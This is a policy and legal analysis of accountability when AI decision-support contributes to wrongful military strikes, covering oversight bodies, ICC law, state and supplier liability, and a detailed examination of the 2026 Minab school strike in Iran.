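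The counts also have weaknesses. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and it has become harder to tell whose aircraft carried out a strike. That page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions, while the study's minimums total 104 for only four years. The study probably includes a wider set of allegations.

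Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version of the study in The Intercept, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair, but the study's figures are so coarse that they could hide an improvement as easily as a deterioration, and the article accepts that other factors contributed. Manson reports that the first Maven models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. Those accuracy rates may not apply to Somalia, since developers had first trained the models on drone footage from there. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but the study's data can't confirm that either.

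A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders can't make this comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. If other commands keep records like those for the 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria, the Pentagon may not be able to make it either. Outsiders are also getting less evidence. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

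### What legislators can find out

Legislators can in principle see records that the public can't, but the laws that give them this access often exclude particular operations. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examined oversight bodies in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia. It found that at most one could lawfully receive notice, within 72 hours of authorisation, that its government was deploying an autonomous cyber weapon.

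Their study doesn't cover air strikes, which often come under different committees and laws. The Pentagon must already notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of some lethal operations outside major war zones. But being told about a strike won't help a committee examine the use of AI unless someone recorded the software's part in it.

In October 2026, House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked the White House for a closed briefing on how it preserves records of AI inputs and outputs, what its contracts with suppliers provide, and whether chatbots had caused earlier incidents. Their letter was mainly about President Trump's own use of chatbots, but it also cited the strike on the school in Minab (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). As ranking members, the senior minority-party members of their committees, they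 can request a briefing but can't compel one alone. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI results that they rely on in making decisions, but each agency judges when that applies, which Wilkinson notes leaves a large grey area.

Several of the Senate's 2026 bills on military AI would require records. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon retain records of targeting decisions, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's would require audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses, and Senator Adam Schiff's would set up repositories for incidents and system failures. The Senate's draft of the annual defence act also included an incident repository. But Just Security found that the bills give little guidance on what the military must keep to reconstruct a decision, and that none provides for reviews or investigations after strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm. A repository of technical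 failures might omit the warehouse case, because the software ran normally and only the database was out of date.

*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. But written answers are easy to polish. Malik and colleagues propose that oversight bodies question the technical reviewers themselves in closed session, because a false account is harder to maintain under follow-up questions than in writing.

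A committee could apply the same idea to targeting without publishing any secrets. Its staff with security clearances would pick twenty strikes at random from the military's log and ask the command to produce the record for each, including whether AI was used. If the command could produce only six, the committee would know that most of the command's strikes could not be properly investigated, whatever the policy required.

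## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision goes wrong

Suppose the force kept perfect records of the strike on the furniture warehouse. Investigators know that a model labelled the building a missile store because of an old database entry, that an officer approved the strike after 40 seconds, and that twelve people died. Punishing someone will do little to prevent a similar strike unless that person is able to prevent one. The officer, the commander, the official who put the model into service, the company that supplied it, and the state could each be held responsible.

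States agree that machines can't be held responsible for violations of the law of war, but in *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) ask how states would ensure accountability in practice.

### The officer's honest mistake

The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians taking no direct part in the fighting, and a parallel crime covers civilian property. To prove the crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor has to show that the accused directed an attack, that civilians were its object, and that the accused meant them to be. Under the statute's general rule, a person knows about a consequence if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

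The officer in the warehouse case meant to destroy missiles and mistakenly believed that the building held them. Under the statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element of the crime. This one does, because an officer who believes the target is a missile store doesn't mean to attack civilians. The statute doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable, although judges are unlikely to believe that an absurd mistake was honest.

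International courts have differed on the mental state required for conviction. In the Galić case, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness, meaning that the accused knew of the risk and went ahead anyway. ICC judges required direct intent in a 2008 ruling on two Congolese militia leaders. An officer who made an honest, careful mistake would escape conviction under either test, but one who suspected that the label was wrong and didn't care might be convicted only under the first.

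An officer who trusted a human analyst would have the same defence, but AI changes the evidence for it. A screen that reads "missile storage, 0.94" supports the officer's claim to have believed it, while a log showing that the officer opened and closed a warning about old data undermines that claim.

The harder case is an officer who knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong. An officer who approves one strike can say that the target was probably lawful. If the officer approves 50, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 recommendations are right is about half of one percent (0.9^50). A prosecutor could argue that the officer knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the officer never made civilians the object of any particular attack.

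No court has settled who is responsible when an AI-assisted military decision goes wrong. Bo notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody has yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with AI-enabled targeting. Bo expects courts to focus less on direct intent and more on the risks the accused knew about and could have foreseen.

An officer who lacked criminal intent can still face discipline. American military law makes negligent dereliction of duty an offence, so a court-martial could convict an officer for skipping a required check even if it did not find that anyone committed a war crime.

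### Heller and Bo on human and machine error

Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and never panics. Real soldiers get tired and frightened, and they misjudge what they see. If a soldier attacks a civilian lorry in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank, the law treats the attack as an accident. Heller says the law treats a cruise missile that malfunctions without warning the same way. On this view, the lack of anyone to punish counts against autonomous weapons only if the problem is worse with them than with human soldiers.

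Whether a model makes accountability worse can depend on the measure. Suppose human analysts send forward 20 wrong targets in every 1,000, and investigators find someone at fault in five of those cases. A model sends forward ten, and investigators find someone at fault in one. The number of wrongful strikes for which nobody answers falls from 15 to nine, but the share for which somebody answers also falls, from a quarter to a tenth. Heller would presumably welcome the change because fewer civilians die. But if the force uses the model to strike 3,000 targets instead of 1,000, at the same rates, nobody will answer for 27 wrongful strikes, and the model does worse on both measures.

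Bo replies that the comparison doesn't fit the way armed forces use AI. Most are combining people and software, so a wrong strike usually has several linked causes and can't be classed as either human error or machine error. An officer may make what the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik calls a forced error, a mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. If the software hides the date of the database entry and headquarters allows 20 seconds for each target, the officer who approves the warehouse has made an error that almost anyone in the same position would have made.

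Bo also objects to using the present record as the standard. Armed forces rarely publish how often people choose the wrong target, so there is little to compare a model with. If existing law lets most mistaken strikes pass without consequences, that may be a reason to improve the law for everyone. Bo cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how targeting staff can blame the commander's demands while the commander blames the intelligence, so everyone involved feels innocent.

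Heller's rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), accepts that decision support deserves separate study and that Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel is a cause for concern. But Heller objects to Bo's suggestion that such software "hampers" its users by shaping their choices. If it helps them identify targets more accurately, he says, "enables" would be the better word. He argues that a state that wants to use a weapon must prove that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers would in that kind of fighting.

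Heller concludes that we want people in the loop if we can't trust the machine and out of it if we can. This doesn't follow from accuracy alone. If 980 of 1,000 strike recommendations are right, reviewers who reject 49 of the good ones and catch ten of the 20 bad ones raise the number of errors from 20 to 59. But the force can usually strike a wrongly spared missile store later, whereas it could not have undone the ten wrongful strikes that the reviewers prevented.

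Heller is right that whether software makes targeting less accurate is an empirical question, and nothing in Bo's argument shows that it must. But Bo has the stronger argument about decision support and accountability. A model could halve the number of mistakes while making it harder to hold anyone responsible for the rest, and that would not count as a loss under Heller's test.

### What makes a commander liable

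Commanders can be guilty of a war crime they neither ordered nor intended. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, sets out the elements of command responsibility, whose wording varies slightly between treaties.

There has to be a subordinate. The ICC's statute speaks of "forces" and "subordinates", and lawyers generally understand the relationship as one between people.

The commander must have effective control over that subordinate, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish crimes or refer them for prosecution. At the trial of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, the judges considered whether he could issue orders and have them obeyed, discipline and remove his fighters, and send them into battle or pull them out.

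The commander must also have known about the crimes or had no excuse for not knowing. For military commanders, the ICC's test is whether they "should have known", which is close to negligence and far easier to prove than the intent required of the person who committed the crime.

Finally, the commander must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures within their power. Trial judges convicted Bemba in 2016, but the appeals judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do as a commander whose troops were in another country.

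Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's crime. Suppose two analysts notice that the model keeps labelling occupied apartment blocks as barracks, and they approve the strikes anyway to meet a quota. If their colonel sees the complaints and does nothing, the doctrine applies just as it would without the software, because the analysts are subordinates who knowingly attacked civilians and the colonel could have stopped them.

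### Can software be a subordinate?

In the warehouse case, no subordinate committed a crime, because the approving officer made an honest mistake. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes filling this gap by treating the software as a "digital subordinate". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to see that the system is properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to intervene would mean monitoring the system and being able to override it. Discipline would fall on the people behind the software, since nobody can discipline a program. The proposal is attractive because its "should have known" standard would prevent a commander from avoiding responsibility by not asking about error rates.

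The knowledge element fits the proposal best, and the other elements fit badly. A commander who receives three reports of mislabelled warehouses, or who never asks for test results, plausibly should have known that more mistakes would follow.

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a commander's power to restrict an autonomous weapon to one area or switch it off resembles control over soldiers. Spadaro answers that commanders make the same decisions about every weapon, including artillery, which nobody considers a subordinate. A colonel may also have less control over a targeting model than over a howitzer if the supplier runs the model on its own computers and retrains it.

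A more serious problem is that software can't intend anything, so it can't commit a crime that requires intent. Buchan and Tsagourias say the forbidden act is enough even without intent, just as a commander may remain liable for failing to prevent a killing by a soldier who has an excuse such as mental illness. Spadaro replies that an excuse is an exception for a particular person, whereas no machine ever has a guilty mind.

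Their exchange concerns weapons that attack by themselves. The analogy is weaker still with decision support, because the software only displayed a label. An officer and an aircrew attacked the warehouse, believing that it held missiles. Under Scharf and Bazzy's proposal, a court would convict the commander of failing to prevent a crime that neither these people nor the software committed.

Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as a kind of commander, since each has authority over part of the system. But many of them are civilians, and the ICC's statute is more lenient towards civilian superiors, who are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A civilian programmer who was merely careless about the training data would therefore not be liable, unless judges rewrote that test as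 well.

They offer a second route, in which people who knowingly rely on a risky system become accessories to the acts of a "digital co-perpetrator". They base this on the case of Germain Katanga, whom the ICC convicted in 2014 for helping to arm fighters who massacred villagers at Bogoro in the Democratic Republic of Congo. But Katanga was helping people who he knew had a criminal purpose. An officer who helps a headquarters strike what everyone there believes to be missile stores is not assisting such a group.

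The proposal is right that it is wrong to keep using a targeting system after clear signs that it picks out civilians. A legislature could make this a separate offence, with a lighter penalty than for a war crime and without claiming that software obeys orders. Scharf and Bazzy prefer that judges make the change because they fear that treaty negotiations would weaken the Geneva Conventions. A national law would avoid those negotiations, but it would bind only the country that passed it.

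Spadaro's objection also does not change commanders' existing duties. They must still supervise the people who use the software, and the law of command responsibility remains a guide to what that supervision involves.

### The official who put the model into service

Some official signed the document that allowed headquarters to use the model. Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that, despite the talk of autonomy, someone is nearly always plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a system and for its consequences.

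That is more convincing as a moral claim than as a prediction about courts. To convict the official of helping with a war crime, a prosecutor would again have to prove that a crime took place and that the official knowingly contributed to it. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta suggests a possible way round this. If the duty to review new weapons binds the individuals who carry out the reviews as well as the state, Gaeta argues, a serious failure to fulfil it could itself make them criminally liable. This would considerably extend Article 36, which is addressed to states.

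Discipline is more realistic. An inquiry would need to show only that the official approved the model without the required tests, or ignored results showing that it did badly on buildings. The official could then lose the post or the authority to approve systems. Timing makes this harder with AI, because the supplier may have retrained the model a dozen times since the official approved it, and the official may have moved to another job. A successor who inherits the model without reading its test results can truthfully say they never approved it.

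### The supplier

The ICC can try only individuals, so it cannot try the company that built the system. Some countries allow prosecutors to charge companies. An engineer who deliberately built a system to kill civilians could face charges like anyone else. Civil claims are the more obvious remedy for a defective model. A claimant would normally have to show that the model was defective or that the company was careless, and that this caused the deaths.

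American law makes such claims very hard to win. After the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, relatives of the passengers sued the United States and several companies that had worked on the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected the claims in 1992. Congress had kept the government immune from claims over combat activities, and the court extended that protection to the companies.

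Suppliers have another defence, which the US Supreme Court set out in 1988. A contractor escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. This defence fits a machine-learning model less well than a helicopter door, because the model's reliance on old database entries came from training rather than from a Pentagon specification. A court might therefore reject the defence, but the protection for combat activities would probably still defeat the claim.

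The Future of Life Institute contrasts weapons with self-driving cars, where companies such as Volvo intend to accept full responsibility for accidents, which gives them a strong reason to make the cars safe. A defence ministry could create a similar incentive through a contract that lets it withhold payment when the false-alarm rate exceeds an agreed limit, or that requires the supplier to correct a reported fault within days at its own cost. Such a contract would make the supplier accountable to the ministry but not to victims' families.

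### The state

State responsibility avoids most of the difficulties of criminal law. A claimant has to show that the conduct was the state's and that it broke an international obligation. The first is easy to show, because a state is responsible for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. As West explains, the conduct is still the state's when a system behaves unpredictably, because a state that fields such a system accepts the risk.

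*Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) finds that when a commander authorises a weapon, the state always remains responsible for its effects. It adds that if weapons ever change their own rules beyond a set framework, the law could treat them as agents of the state.

Showing a breach is harder, because a reasonable mistake made after feasible precautions may not count as one. The state's use of AI can make a breach easier to show, because the failure may lie in the choice of tool. If the state gave its officers a model that it had never tested on buildings, the claimant doesn't need to show that any officer was careless.

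A state in breach must stop the violation, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation. The warehouse case requires these remedies because only a state can order every headquarters to stop relying on the faulty data. But families usually need their own government to bring the claim, and an international court can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Iran took the Vincennes case to the International Court of Justice. The United States settled in 1996 and paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, nearly eight years after their deaths and without accepting legal liability.

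### Blame and the nearest human

Because it is so hard to hold anyone further up responsible, an inquiry may blame the officer who pressed the button. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in Elish's account the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. In the aviation cases Elish studied, automation took over more and more of the flying, but responsibility stayed with the pilot.

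A self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's emergency braking to stay off while the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but decided not to charge Uber. The driver, who had been streaming a television programme on a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Elish's argument still applies when the nearest human is at fault, as this driver was, if the blame is out of proportion to the control that person had.

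Military history only partly supports Elish. After the Vincennes and Kabul strikes, the armed forces disciplined nobody, including the people most directly involved. An officer who approves a bad recommendation may be more likely to escape blame than to take too much of it. The risk of a scapegoat probably rises when a case becomes a public scandal and the government needs to show that it has acted.

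People in this position may also feel less responsible. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. The last emergency always ended in a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt.

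Participants with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they understood less and had done less to cause the crash. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of options did not change how much responsibility participants assigned to the system's developer.

The study doesn't test Elish's claim, which is about how others assign blame. Its participants were not soldiers, and nobody could get hurt. An officer who sees one recommendation and two buttons, "approve" and "reject", is in a similar position to the single-option group, except that rejecting a strike saves the warehouse, while rejecting every action couldn't save the drone. The result still gives armed forces a reason to show officers more than one real option, such as waiting for another photograph. But more options may make decisions less accurate,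 because the single-option group made more accurate decisions than the others.

### Discipline without a crime, compensation without fault

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that lawyers have overlooked administrative accountability, meaning the inquiries, sanctions and reforms that a military can use without a criminal trial. It doesn't require proof of intent, so it is well suited to mistakes involving autonomous systems. An inquiry can lead to both a reprimand for one person and a new procedure for everybody. Dickinson adds that officials who do this work come to care about the rules and spread that attitude to their colleagues.

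This is the most practical option for the warehouse case. An inquiry could reprimand an officer who skipped a check, remove an official who approved an untested model, and order a correction to the database. Dickinson concedes that this all depends on officials being willing to act, and the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff show how quickly a government can lose the experts her approach relies on. The force would also be investigating itself, and a general who championed the model has little reason to welcome a finding that it was unfit for use.

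In *War Torts* (2022), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes that states pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not the attack was lawful. The warehouse families would have to show that the state's bomb killed their relatives, but wouldn't need the model's logs or proof that anyone was careless.

Scharf and Bazzy reject criminal liability without fault because it would brand people as war criminals for accidents. That objection doesn't apply to compensation, which accuses nobody of a crime. Paying for every death might also encourage a state to reduce its errors, though the incentive could be weak. At $100,000 for each death, a state that killed 1,000 civilians would owe $100 million, a small part of the cost of a large air campaign. A state could pay promptly without investigating why the model chose the warehouse, then make the same mistake again. States would also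 have to agree to the scheme, and those that expect to pay the most have the least reason to join.

Compensation and discipline therefore serve different purposes, and a force needs both. Families should receive compensation without waiting for an inquiry to identify who was at fault, and the inquiry should continue after they are paid.

### When a model repeats the mistake

Suppose 400 officers in 40 headquarters use the same model. It produces 200 wrong recommendations a month, and the officers catch half of them. That leaves 100 wrongful strikes a month, or an average of one per officer every four months. If a reprimand turned one officer into a perfect reviewer, it would prevent three wrongful strikes a year out of 1,200.

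Discipline also affects the people who hear about it. If the reprimand made all 400 officers careful enough to catch 60 percent of the errors instead of half, it would prevent 20 wrongful strikes a month. But if old database entries caused 80 percent of the wrong recommendations, correcting them would prevent 80 wrongful strikes a month, even if no officer became more careful. Scharf and Bazzy make the related argument that punishing analysts alone would not fix the procedure that reportedly allowed officers to accept Lavender's lists with little scrutiny.

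The people with the power to make such a correction are often not the ones who face consequences:

| Who | Power to correct the error | Likeliest consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officer | Can report it | Reprimand or removal |
| Unit commander | Can restrict the model in one headquarters | Removal from command |
| Official who fielded the model | Can suspend it everywhere | Little, unless the rules name that official |
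| Supplier | Can retrain it, if the customer agrees | Lost payment or a lost contract |
| State | Can order all of these steps | A claim by another state, or voluntary payments |

Disciplining the officer still makes sense if the officer was personally at fault, for example by approving targets without opening their files. If the officer did what the procedure required, a reprimand mostly teaches colleagues to protect themselves. They may reject good recommendations or stop reporting errors that could be traced to them.

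Civil aviation learned to tell these cases apart after two fatal crashes. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after flight-control software, acting on a faulty sensor reading, repeatedly pushed its nose down. The American regulator ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem but left the software in service. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the model until Boeing had changed the software.

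Armed forces could give investigators a similar power to raise an alarm. The commander who receives an investigator's findings may have no authority over a model that 39 other headquarters use. If an inquiry finds a fault in the model or its data, the investigator should also notify the official responsible for the model across all headquarters. That official would have a day to restrict the model or explain in writing why not, and every headquarters would receive the notice.

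The notice would also change the legal position of everyone who received it. The first officer to approve a strike relying on the old entry made an honest mistake. An officer who approved another such strike without checking, after reading the notice, would find it much harder to claim the same, and a commander who let it happen could no longer claim to have had no reason to know.

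## The strike on a school in Minab, followed through each step

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American forces made a mistake very similar to the one in the invented furniture warehouse example. They fired on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while classes were in session. Their target records listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an Iranian military force.

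### The strike and the death toll

The provincial governor said the attack happened at about 10.45 a.m., according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite images reviewed by NPR suggest that the school was hit during a precision strike on the Guard complex next door (Michigan Public, *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported*, 2026).

The evidence that the weapon was American is strong. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, and that the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said in May that the military's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump first blamed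 Iran. By June he was saying that "mistakes are made" in war, but on 24 June he also said, "I don't think it was us."

Published death tolls range from 156 to about 180. The lowest comes from Minab's prosecutor, who listed 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. A fact-finding mission that reports to the UN Human Rights Council counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Iranian officials said more than 175 people died, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave a toll of about 180. The two most detailed counts, from the prosecutor and the UN mission, differ by one death.

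### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building had once belonged to the base. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that Iran fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, removed the nearby watchtowers, opened three public entrances, marked out a sports field and painted the walls blue and pink. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people in front of the walled-off school.

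Anyone with the images can confirm those changes, but the explanation of why American target records did not reflect them comes almost entirely from unnamed officials. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had coded the building as a military target when it passed the data to Central Command. In March, investigators did not yet understand how the old data had reached Central Command.

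A later Los Angeles Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, found part of the answer. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

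The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. These faults are much older than the AI tools the military used in Iran.

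The imagery behind the Minab target was reportedly seven years old. If so, its age can't fully explain the error, because a picture from 2019 would already have shown a fence that Iran had put up by 2016. To catch the error, someone also had to look at the picture and ask whether the building was still military.

The wrong label would also have kept the school off the no-strike list and its pupils out of any estimate of civilian harm, although the school was less than 100 yards from the base, according to Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

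Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", and that this led directly to the strike. The warnings were built into the software staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). It is unclear whether a warning appeared on the school's own file, since the warnings reportedly concerned potential targets in Iran more generally.

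If the sources are right, this may be the most serious failure in the case, because senior officers knew that some of their intelligence was too old to trust. An alert that officers can dismiss is a much weaker safeguard than the 2016 rule, which removed targets with expired intelligence from the list.

### Whether anyone vetted the target

Former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the base was a deliberate target, which staff had probably selected long before the war. They said military lawyers check Central Command's target list, and that reviewers would have looked at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But these officials were describing normal practice, so most of what they said is not evidence of what happened to this target.

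Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign. Nobody has established publicly whether it also asked for target vetting, the optional check by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

Vetting might not have saved the school. The DIA is one of the agencies that vote on a target, and its record was wrong. Other agencies could have repeated the mistake if they relied on the same database. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was probably best placed to catch it by comparing old and new images. Compulsory vetting would be a sensible reform if Central Command skipped vetting, but it would have changed nothing if the agencies voted and nobody objected. The 2016 standards required staff to record the votes, so the Pentagon should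 know which happened.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counter-terrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. According to a House letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026), Central Command's civilian-harm staff had reportedly fallen from more than ten people to one. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress requires the Pentagon to maintain, had gone from more than 30 people to seven. The programme was meant partly to map places such as schools, so a full staff might have identified this school. But the wrong entry had also gone uncorrected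 in the years when more of those posts were filled.

### What part AI played

Klare reports that American forces used Maven throughout the campaign. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

None of this shows that Maven or Claude chose the school. A total for the whole campaign can't establish where one target came from, and staff didn't need software to find a base that had probably been on their list for years. Maven could still have ranked the base, summarised its file or proposed the weapon. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had any role in the strike.

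Albergotti's sources blame people and old data. They say that the military mainly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, and that analysts missed changes in the images and public information about the school. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from the German technology site heise online, likewise reports that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof compares Minab with the American strikes on Kunduz in 2015 and Kabul in 2021. She holds the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026).

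Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. This is plausible for software that compares images or searches the internet, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But a program that relied on the DIA's entry would also have labeled the school a military building. Albergotti also describes a weakness in how the military used image-comparison software. Staff would normally send a target for that analysis only after a reviewer had noticed something odd, so software that might have detected the new wall would not run without that first suspicion.

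*Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, October 2026) gives AI a larger role. It relies on Bloomberg's reporting that the Pentagon, in a report it hasn't published, blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and "an overreliance on AI". Crust News is openly hostile to the administration, and its account is second-hand and the public can't check it against the report. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that AI contributed.

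The October account doesn't necessarily contradict Albergotti's. People may have put the base on the list years earlier, and others may then have trusted software to confirm or rank it in February. "Overreliance" could also mean that staff assumed Maven had the latest data. These possibilities call for different remedies, and outsiders can't know which is right unless the Pentagon publishes its findings.

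Other critics worry more about speed than about any particular output. Defense One (2026) argues that the strike indicates that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. That conclusion needs evidence that reviewers ran out of time, which the strike alone doesn't provide. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is more careful. It accepts that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which officers make judgements.

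If a headquarters could plan only 100 strikes for the first day, the Minab base might have waited a week, and someone might have checked it again in the meantime. With software that lets the same staff plan 1,000 strikes, the base goes on the first day's list with its old entry. CNN's report that officers ignored warnings for "expediency" fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which commanders wanted to hit as much as possible before Iran could react and would have taken the same risk with older tools.

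### The inquiry and the unpublished report

Hegseth announced a command investigation in March, after preliminary findings had pointed to American responsibility. Officials expected it to take months and to include interviews with everyone involved, from planners to those who carried out the strike, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command has held on to it since, according to the CNN report carried by Egypt Independent.

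Officials have given different accounts of how far the inquiry has got. One told CNN that the inquiry needed more time because the mistakes had built up in layers over many years. Cooper said on 19 May that it was "coming to an end", but a Pentagon official still described it as "ongoing" in July.

A separate intelligence review fell behind its usual schedule. Analysts assess strike damage in phases, and they completed the first two for Minab within a week. In the third, DIA analysts normally examine all the available intelligence on what happened. Military leaders had still not ordered that phase by early July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN.

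CNN's sources gave two reasons for the delay. One said the DIA could not do its review while the independent investigation was under way. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment undermined Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. The agency's director later lost his job. The first reason would justify a delay, but if the second is true, the Pentagon put off a standard check because the result might be unwelcome.

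Congress has tried several ways to get the findings. On 12 March, 121 House members wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties in the war. In June, senators from both parties put a clause in the annual defence bill that would limit Hegseth's office to a quarter of its travel funds until it handed over unredacted investigations of Minab and other strikes. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) added that the Minab report was believed to have been finished in May.

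More than two dozen Democratic senators wrote again on 13 July, giving the administration a week to release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). They also asked for an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a repeat. House members complained in their letter of 8 October that the Pentagon still had not publicly accepted responsibility or released its findings.

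A week later, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the report to be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also covered the plan. No published version had appeared by the end of November.

In September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". The mission is not a court, and reasonable grounds is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. Human Rights Watch concluded more narrowly that the military had broken the law of war by failing to take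 feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school.

The reported alerts matter to both arguments because an officer who dismissed a warning that the DIA's entry was out of date would find it hard to claim an honest mistake.

### The premises tested against Minab

The premise that reviewers have time to check cannot be judged for the last days before the war, because nobody has published how long they had or how many targets they were checking. They had plenty of time in the years before that. The strike came at least nine years after the fence was built and about six years after the analyst's note. Staff missed the school throughout that period, so the earlier failure would have happened without AI.

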